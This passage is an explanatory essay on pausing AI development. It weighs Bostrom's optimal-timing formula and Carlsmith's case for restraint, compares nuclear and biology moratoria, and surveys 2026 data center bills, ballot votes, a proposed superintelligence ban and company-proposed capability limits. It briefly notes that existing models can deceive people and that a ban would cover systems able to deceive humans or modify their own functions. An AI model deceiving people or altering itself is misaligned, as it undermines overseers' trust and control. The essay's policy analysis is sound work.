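Suppose that an average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07 percent of healthy 20-year-olds die each year, and people who always faced that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching the system has a chance x of killing everyone at once, launching it beats never launching it when

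(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

#### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. The best delay, in years, is

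(1/r) × ln(p × (m + r) / (m − n))

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m now (1 in 40) and n after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If p is 50 percent and the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

The table gives the best delay for several cases, taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

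| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% | Stop waiting when risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

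Long delays are worthwhile only when the danger is great and safety research makes slow but real progress. A short delay is enough if research is fast, and if research achieves almost nothing, waiting mostly lets people die of other causes.

Bostrom also considers a pause that begins only when developers have a system ready to launch. He assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the actual system, so the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is then often about 1.3 years, which is when he assumes fast progress ends. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward the capability and then go slowly before using it.

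#### What the calculation leaves out

The simplest problem with Bostrom's formula is its death rate. It has 2.5 percent of people dying each year, but Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or just under 0.8 percent of the world's population. The rate is too high because the formula spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people with 40 years left die near the end of them. The formula therefore overstates the number of lives lost to a short pause by more than a factor of three.

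With a death rate of 0.75 percent, a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. Eleven years is too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the best delay is probably still years long.

The results also depend on assumptions that nobody can check. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch now. If people also value next year's life 3 percent less than this year's, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If, in addition, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch now.

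Critics object more that the calculation counts only people who are already alive, so the loss of all future generations adds nothing to the harm of extinction. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, counting everyone who might ever live, even very long delays could be worth a small reduction in the risk. One critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality, and added that governments plan nuclear waste storage for people centuries from now. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on waste than on the comfort of living voters, and that his calculation is one part of a fuller moral view, which he does not claim to have given.

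Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the calculation reflects the wishes of even living people. He expects that most people would not accept a 95 percent chance, or even a 1 percent chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live a thousand years. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that a patient can use a surgeon's estimate of the risks and still make the decision. That is a fair reply, but a limited one, because a patient decides only for himself.

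#### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. He lists fourteen ways, and nuclear history bears on several of them.

A pause might exempt national security, moving AI work from companies to the military. Nuclear moratoria had the same gap. The US Navy kept building reactors for submarines throughout the years when American utilities ordered none. A pause might also push work into other countries. When Italy closed its reactors, it bought electricity from French ones, which did no great harm because France ran its reactors well. AI work that moved to a less careful developer could do more harm.

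A short pause could also become a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it. The people in charge are rarely very old or very ill, so they personally gain by waiting for a safer system. When the postponed launch date arrives, other healthy people are in charge, and they have the same reason to wait.

He thinks the risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company that uses its head start to work on safety can pause only until a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a movement that stigmatizes the technology. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left to show the others the technology's benefits. The nuclear record is consistent with his point about governments, since Japan's halt was easier to reverse than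 Germany's, which had a mass movement behind it.

### The case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, considers the possibility of a realistic situation in which humanity survives only if developers slow down to make their systems safe. He argues that if such a situation exists, anyone who rules out slowing down is planning for humanity to die in it. At a minimum, he thinks people should build the ability to stop in case the evidence gets worse.

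He accepts Bostrom's point that delaying AI would lead to more deaths, but he calculates that a longer delay is justified. He puts the yearly chance of death at 0.75 percent and the yearly chance of a civilization-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. If the risk starts out moderately high, he thinks the first few years of safety work would easily achieve that.

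Carlsmith treats nuclear regulation partly as a model. He thinks it is reasonable to require AI companies to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants and airliners, and to have a neutral body check it before they proceed. He expects developers would need to do this at every new level of capability, so he doesn't imagine a single pause that ends once researchers have solved the problem.

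But Carlsmith criticizes advocates who would keep a pause in place until someone proves that AI is safe, or who think restraint is worthwhile however small the risk. Regulators made a similar mistake whenever they applied ALARA to radiation doses without putting a price on each further reduction. His remedy is to keep comparing the benefits of another year of delay with its harms, which is also the best answer to Barnett's worry about a pause that no test could end.

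### Does AI resemble nuclear power?

#### The safety record

People can call the restrictions on nuclear power excessive because reactors have run long enough to give a rough death rate. Nobody has run a superintelligent system, so no such rate exists for one.

Opponents of a pause reply that it would stop AI's track record from growing. Geoengineering is stuck in this way because its opponents say that nobody has shown it to be safe and also oppose the experiments that could. Opponents of an AI pause add that reactors also had a short record when the public turned against them, and that if regulators had waited for certainty in 1960, they still would not have it.

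Supporters of a pause can draw their best answer from the same history. Engineers did not learn from small reactors that a molten core in a large one might break through the containment building. People may learn just as little from AI systems they can still check about systems they can't.

#### The worst accident

The nuclear debate compares Chernobyl's death toll with the deaths from coal, but the AI debate also involves a possible risk of human extinction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, about twice the 4.2 million that Lang's linear scenario, a high estimate, attributes to the reactors that were never built. An AI restriction that removed a risk of that size could therefore be worthwhile even if it caused 4.2 million deaths.

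AI Impacts points out that two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. Regulation that allowed five large failures in seventy years was good enough for reactors but might not be for AI. Engineers also learned from Three Mile Island, whereas an AI failure that caused human extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

Critics answer that multiplying a speculative probability by 8 billion people can justify almost any restriction. That is a good reason to ask where the probability comes from, but it does not show that the probability is zero. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths, can consistently regard an AI pause as repeating the nuclear mistake on a larger scale.

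#### What plays the part of coal

Epidemiologists can estimate the deaths from coal burned in place of nuclear power, but it is harder to say what people would use in place of AI that was never built.

For Bostrom, the deaths that a pause might fail to prevent are ordinary ones, which number 170,000 a day. If superintelligence would soon have prevented most of them, each month of a pause would lead to more deaths than the estimates above attribute to all the missing reactors. But nobody has shown that superintelligence would do this, or how soon. The benefit of reactors was known, because some were already running and replacing coal when others closed. A pause would also leave existing AI in use, along with specialized systems that might produce some of the same medicines as superintelligence. Carlsmith expects these to supply part of the benefit, and warns supporters of a pause not to pretend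 that they would supply all of it.

Critics can fairly reply that few people in the 1970s were counting deaths from soot either. The harm was real before anyone had measured it well, and a benefit that nobody sees is hard to argue for in parliament, even when it is large. That is a reason to estimate the harms and lost benefits of a pause before starting one.

#### Plants and software

A reactor takes years to build on a site that opponents can see and visit, whereas someone can copy a trained AI model in minutes. AI Impacts adds that an inspector might not be able to tell a data center training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine.

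Training the most advanced models still takes enormous numbers of chips, so AI resembles nuclear power more than most software does. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers paused and that pace continued, a group with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, but doubts that governments could detect secret research on algorithms without frightening levels of surveillance.

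Ending an AI pause would also differ from resuming reactor construction. Reactor builders lost skills and suppliers during their long gaps, whereas AI developers might return to better chips and algorithms than they had left, and their first new systems could be a sudden jump in ability. Barnett thinks governments would foresee the jump and refuse to lift the pause. Supporters of a pause can reply that a gradual return, with checks at each stage, would avoid the jump.

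This difference weakens the concern that a ban on AI development would become permanent. Critics often argue both that a ban could last forever and that it could not be enforced. Each may be true in different circumstances, but the more easily software developers can evade a ban, the less likely it is to be permanent. The remaining risk is that careful developers would stop while others continued.

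#### Rivalry

Denmark could give up nuclear reactors without worrying that Sweden would use its reactors to dominate the Danes. Reactors make electricity, which neighbors can sell to each other, and a country that builds them first gains little power over one that doesn't. Companies and armed forces expect much more from AI, so a country that stopped developing it while others continued would take a larger risk.

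Grace argued in 2022 that AI is not necessarily an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith develops the point with an example. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Suppose also, using invented values, that survival is worth 100 in a world led by one's own country, 40 in a world led by the rival, and 70 in a shared one.

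If the rival goes slowly, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and going slowly is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so going slowly is better. If the rival races and wins, the result is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, so a country that expects a race should join it. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, so a government that announces its rival will never cooperate may lead the rival to race.

The critics' best reply is that the example applies only if both governments believe in the danger, since a government that thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will race regardless. Carlsmith accepts this, and also worries that a pause could let authoritarian countries catch up, or concentrate power over AI in a single project or government.

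Carlsmith sees a further obstacle in deciding when a pause should end. The NRC can judge an American company's secret designs without passing them to its competitors. An international body would have to judge American and Chinese systems with inspectors whom neither government fully trusts, and each safety case might reveal the algorithms that the other side wants. He thinks limits on chips and data centers could still hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less confident that rivals could agree on when to let each other continue.

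## Laws and votes to halt AI, compared with nuclear moratoria

When Barnett and Bostrom warned about an endless AI pause in 2023, no American legislature was close to imposing one. In 2026, members of Congress wrote bills that would do so, two governors suspended permits for large data centers, and voters in ten states decided local measures about them. Almost every restriction that has taken effect applies to data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, and not to the models themselves.

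In 2025, "AI moratorium" meant a pause on state regulation of AI, which is nearly the opposite of a halt to building AI. That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in section 43201 according to the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. Center for American Progress Action argues in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* that the moratorium would also have kept towns from limiting data centers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

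### The bill to stop building data centers

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June.

The bill covers a site of any size if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers a site above 20 megawatts, roughly the demand of 16,000 American homes, if the site has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers, as AI hardware often requires. Press accounts usually describe the bill simply as covering sites above 20 megawatts.

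The moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The government would have to approve AI products before their release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and new policies would have to prevent job losses. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Affected communities could refuse them. One of the laws would also have to state that the moratorium was over.

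A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting these conditions. But repeal would also need both chambers and usually the president's signature, so the moratorium would continue if Congress were deadlocked. Supporters can see this as the purpose of the bill, since companies that wanted to build would have a strong reason to accept regulation. The danger is that a majority able to stop construction might never agree on all the conditions. Ocasio-Cortez's office calls the prohibition temporary in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That is the intention, but the bill's text does not guarantee it.

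Neither version has passed. The House bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

### Which state and local moratoria took effect

Legislators in 14 states had proposed data center moratoria by June 8, 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). The minimum size of site the moratoria would cover ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin.

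Nine of the 14 bills had a fixed end date or length, such as one year in New Hampshire and three years in Pennsylvania. Virginia's would end when utilities had connected every waiting project to the grid, or in July 2028 at the latest. Three others would end only when a condition was met, with no final date. South Carolina's would last until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework". The institute lists no end for Maryland's.

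Two of the bills passed their legislatures, but neither had become law by the summer. Maine's would have stopped data centers above 20 megawatts until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. According to WRE News' *Maine Governor Vetoes Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), she would have signed it with an exemption for a $550 million project in the town of Jay. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June and required a study due no sooner than 18 months after the law took effect, so construction could have resumed at least six months before the study was due.

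New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order on July 14 instead of signing the bill. It tells the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until another department finishes a statewide study of their impact. *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Day, says the governor's office promised a freeze of up to one year but the order contains no such limit. Projects that need only local permits can go ahead, as can sites that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The Associated Press noted that New York already had hardly any large data centers.

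Texas matters far more to the industry, with 88 gigawatts of data centers planned there. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, reports that Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, began a pause on new grid approvals and state permits in August and widened it in September. In November the state elected Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants a moratorium until the legislature passes protections. Republicans still control the state senate, so those protections will need a deal between the parties.

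Thomas, whose firm tracks data center projects, counts nine states with a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. These states hold 41 percent of the country's planned capacity, and Texas alone accounts for more than half of that. The pledges concern new construction, so they threaten the 57 gigawatts that builders have already started less. Most of the candidates said the pause would last until new rules were ready.

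Arizona passed a three-year moratorium on new tax breaks for data centers, which does not stop anyone from building them. Sanders's office said in March that more than 100 towns and counties had enacted moratoria on data centers. In July, Jones Day said more than 100 had "adopted or considered" one, so the March figure may include some that never passed.

### What voters decided in November

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, an article for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports that voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of the 41 local ballot contests held on November 3. They had done the same in all six contests earlier in the year, so the two counts that appear in the press, 40 of 41 and 46 of 47, are both correct. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Three more votes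 were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

The 40 results include 27 measures that voters approved and 13 that they rejected because a yes would have helped data centers. Nine of the 40 were advisory. Only three, all in Maine, were moratoria in the usual sense, and each lasted six months. Seventeen were bans, five complete and twelve with exceptions or a size limit, often 25 megawatts. Most of the binding votes therefore had no exit condition, though a town can usually repeal its ban with another vote.

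*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists five Ohio towns where the measures won at least 70 percent of the vote. But the places that voted were not a random sample. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, shows that 31 of the first 38 measures reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, so opponents were already organized in those places. Supporters of an amendment to Ohio's constitution that would have banned data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect the required 413,487 signatures in time.

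Ohio polling suggests the feeling extends beyond those towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October survey in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Support is lower among politicians. Among the winners of November's elections, 35 percent of governors and 16 percent of members of Congress support a ban or moratorium at some level of government, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

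### Are data center protests the new anti-nuclear movement?

Some commentators think Americans are repeating the mistake they made with nuclear power. *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Alex Pfeiffer, a former Trump White House official, compares data center protesters with the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire. Police arrested more than 1,400 people when the group occupied the site in 1977. Pfeiffer argues that the alliance failed to stop Seabrook but the anti-nuclear movement still won, because the country stopped ordering reactors and lost the suppliers and skills to build them. He thinks a data center moratorium would be just as permanent.

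The nuclear industry did lose suppliers and skills, as Vogtle showed, but the rest of the history is shakier. Activists founded the Clamshell Alliance in 1976, when reactor orders had already fallen from 42 a year to three, so protest at Seabrook cannot have caused the collapse. Nobody had declared a temporary halt either. Demand for data centers also exceeds supply, which was not true of American reactors in 1975, and a company that cannot build in one county will try the next.

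A second opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition*, blames foreign influence. It cites a Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts, 200 of which were assigned to slow American AI. So few accounts do little to explain 70 percent majorities in Ohio towns.

Voters give more ordinary reasons. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on the grid. Barrett (2026) reports in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* that voters made their power bills an election issue. In Texas, tax breaks angered people in rural counties that were losing schools, and an organizer told Ruddock that data centers felt like "kicking rural Texas while they were down".

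These complaints have little to do with superintelligence, and they evoke little of the dread that Slovic found people felt about reactors. They are more like the early objections to heated water in rivers and lakes, or the Clamshell Alliance's description of nuclear power as an "economic catastrophe". Such objections are easier to address than dread, because a developer can pay for its own grid connection or use less water. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez combines both kinds of complaint, so a voter worried about electricity prices may end up supporting AI safety conditions.

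Data center bans may also affect health in the opposite way from nuclear moratoria. Utilities that gave up reactors often burned coal or gas instead, whereas an unbuilt data center uses no power. Thomas reports that developers have begun building their own gas plants to avoid long waits for the grid, so a local ban can keep the air cleaner for nearby residents. Whether it reduces pollution overall depends on where the company builds instead and what powers the grid there. The main losses from a ban are jobs, tax revenue and any benefits of the extra computing, though few towns can estimate those benefits.

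Local bans also do little to restrict AI itself. People in a town without a data center can still use a chatbot running in another state. Bans raise the cost of computing and slow its growth if enough places adopt them, but they do not stop anyone from training a model.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders went further on September 23, 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

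The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Existing models can already deceive people, so the reach of this ban would depend heavily on how the department interpreted "precursor characteristics".

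The definition of superintelligence raises the same difficulty. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, sets a lower bar. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. If matching human performance is enough, the ban could soon cover products people already use. The department would then have to supervise their destruction, which is closer to a phase-out than to a ban on new construction.

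Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. Sanders also warned in speeches of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. People who oppose a pause cite Chernobyl too, but for the public's reaction to it rather than the accident itself.

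The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but few members of either party support anything this strict, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement the aim of American policy. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes such a deal without a permanent ban. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the group recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown each could verify.

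### A lawsuit, and limits proposed by the companies

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. Much of their case consists of the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

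Nuclear opponents made a narrower claim in the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971. They asked the judges to make a federal agency follow a federal law, and the judges sent the matter back to the agency. No comparable agency exists for AI, so a court that granted the new request would have to decide which models to stop and when to let the companies resume. That is a lot to ask of a judge, so if the nonprofits win anything, it will probably be less than they asked for.

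AI companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We must pace the frontier* in September. According to the findings in the Senate data center bill, he had said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had set a similar condition, that other companies and countries also pause.

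OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman want laboratories to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

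This moratorium has a repeated exit condition, so it needs a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward and can make them more capable without improving their text prediction. Reactor regulators had an easier task, because they could use a reactor's power in megawatts to estimate roughly how much heat would remain if its cooling system failed.

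### Do the polls show a taboo?

Americans are uneasy about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of adults held that view and 8 percent said development was too slow. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

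Unease about a technology is not enough to make it taboo, and people who say it is developing too fast may still want it. People also keep choosing to use AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from about 800 million a year earlier, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. Electricity customers never had to decide whether to use nuclear power, because power from every source comes through the same wire, whereas using a chatbot requires a decision, though an employer or a school sometimes makes it for the user.

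People could use chatbots daily and still treat superintelligence as unthinkable, just as most of them accept medical X-rays and reject nuclear weapons. The 73 percent figure is about that more distant danger, and it fits Bostrom's fear better than the votes on data centers do. It is still far from his "permafrost", since company leaders openly promote advanced AI and the president describes winning the race to superintelligence as a national goal. Polls also don't predict very well what companies will build, since American reactor orders collapsed while most people still approved of new plants.

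### Two reactor laws that waited for a waste site

California has the clearest American example of a nuclear moratorium designed to end once a condition is met. In 1976 activists put Proposition 15 on the ballot, a measure that could have closed existing plants and blocked new ones. Days before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws as an alternative, and voters rejected the proposition by about two to one.

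One of those laws bars the state's energy commission from approving a new reactor until it finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level nuclear waste. The commission must report that finding to the legislature, and either chamber can overrule it. In 1978 the commission concluded that no such method existed. That year San Diego's utility gave up Sundesert, a nuclear plant it had planned to build in the desert, after failing to get an exemption.

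Utilities challenged California's law because Congress had left radiation safety to the federal government alone. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. California argued that its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for it. The justices accepted this and declined to investigate the legislators' actual motives. They held that states may still decide whether they need a power plant and can afford it.

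Critics can fairly say that the ruling let legislators stop reactors out of fear as long as they gave economic reasons. The ruling is encouraging for opponents of data centers, since states have traditionally regulated land use and electricity prices. But it depended on which powers Congress had left to the states, and Congress could leave them less power over AI, as the House tried to do in 2025.

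Illinois passed a similar law in 1987. Nobody could start building a new reactor until the head of the state's environmental agency found that the federal government had an approved way to dispose of the waste. The legislature could also approve a particular plant without that finding. Illinois was not hostile to nuclear power. It has more reactors than any other state, they supply about half of its electricity, and they kept running during the moratorium.

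The United States still has no permanent site for nuclear waste, so neither state's condition has been met. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, but Nevada fought the choice, and federal funding for the project stopped more than a decade ago. Illinois ended its moratorium anyway. A law signed in December 2023 allowed small reactors, and another signed in January 2026, when demand for electricity was rising, allowed large ones. Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia had already repealed their own restrictions, in 2016, 2017 and 2022. In each of these states, politicians changed their minds about nuclear power while the country still had no permanent waste site.

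### Three pauses in biology

Biologists ended a moratorium on genetic research much faster. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, a major funder of American medical research, turned the advice into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the fears faded.

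Most of the people who judged the risks at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments themselves. They knew the subject best, but they also had good reason to find the risk manageable. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not trust that arrangement. In July 1976 it stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study the question. The panel recommended allowing the work with some added safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so an early local moratorium need not drive an industry away.

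A harder dispute began in 2014 over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how it might evolve. That October the White House paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS until the government had a new policy. The pause affected about 20 projects, some of which later received exemptions. After meetings and reports by an advisory board and the National Academies, the health department adopted a system of expert review in December 2017, and funding resumed. The new policy did not settle the dispute. Critics thought the reviews too secretive and too rare, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind.

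### What went with an ending

The table sets the biology pauses beside four nuclear halts and the AI restrictions of 2026.

| Halt | Who imposed it | Exit condition | Who judges it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some DNA experiments, 1974 | Leading biologists | Agreement on precautions | Scientists at a conference | 7 months |
| DNA work in Cambridge, 1976 | City council | Report from a residents' panel | City council | 7 months |
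| Reactor operating licenses, 1979 | NRC | List of new requirements | NRC | About a year |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | White House | New review policy | Federal health officials | 3 years |
| New Swiss reactors, 1990 | Voters | Fixed date | Nobody | 10 years |
| New reactors in Illinois, 1987 | Legislature | Approved waste disposal | Head of a state agency | 36 years for small reactors, 38 for large |
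| New reactors in California, 1976 | Legislature | Approved waste disposal | State energy commission | Condition unmet after 50 years |
| Large data centers in New York, 2026 | Governor | Impact study | State officials | Began in July 2026 |
| AI data centers, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Congress | Several new laws | Congress | Not enacted |
| Advanced AI, Sanders and Casar | Congress | New department with rules | The new department | Not enacted |
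| Superintelligence, Sanders and Casar | Congress | None | Nobody | Not enacted |

In the four shortest cases, the people who imposed the halt could meet the condition for lifting it themselves, by writing rules or finishing a report, and they did. California and Illinois made their halts depend on a federal waste site that neither state could build or speed up. Switzerland's moratorium ended on its fixed date, but Germany's three-month moratorium of 2011 also had an end date, and it became a phase-out.

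By this standard New York's pause looks likely to end, since state officials control the study and the governor has publicly promised a year. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill resembles the one on gain-of-function research because it ends when rules exist, without requiring proof that AI is safe. That avoids one of Barnett's routes to an indefinite pause. But a president who disliked the new department could leave it understaffed while the pause continued. The rules might also be too demanding for any company to meet, which would turn the pause into a de facto halt.

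The data center bill is closer to California's law. Some of its conditions may be impossible to meet, such as ensuring that a data center never raises anyone's electricity bill. The bill quotes a 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement asks for "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" before a ban is lifted. Both are reasonable conditions for building something that might kill everyone, but nobody is responsible for determining when they have been met.

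These cases are too few to establish what makes a moratorium end. The well-documented ones may be unusual, and several possible causes occur together in them. The biology pauses had achievable conditions, covered a narrow set of experiments, and stopped people who were eager to resume. The state reactor laws had none of these features, and for most of their history hardly any American utility wanted to order a reactor. If Illinois had lifted its moratorium in 1995, it would probably have gained no reactors. The moratorium therefore lasted partly because few people objected to it and partly because its condition was hard to meet. AI companies would object strongly, so an AI moratorium is less likely to be forgotten, and a fight over its exit condition is almost certain.
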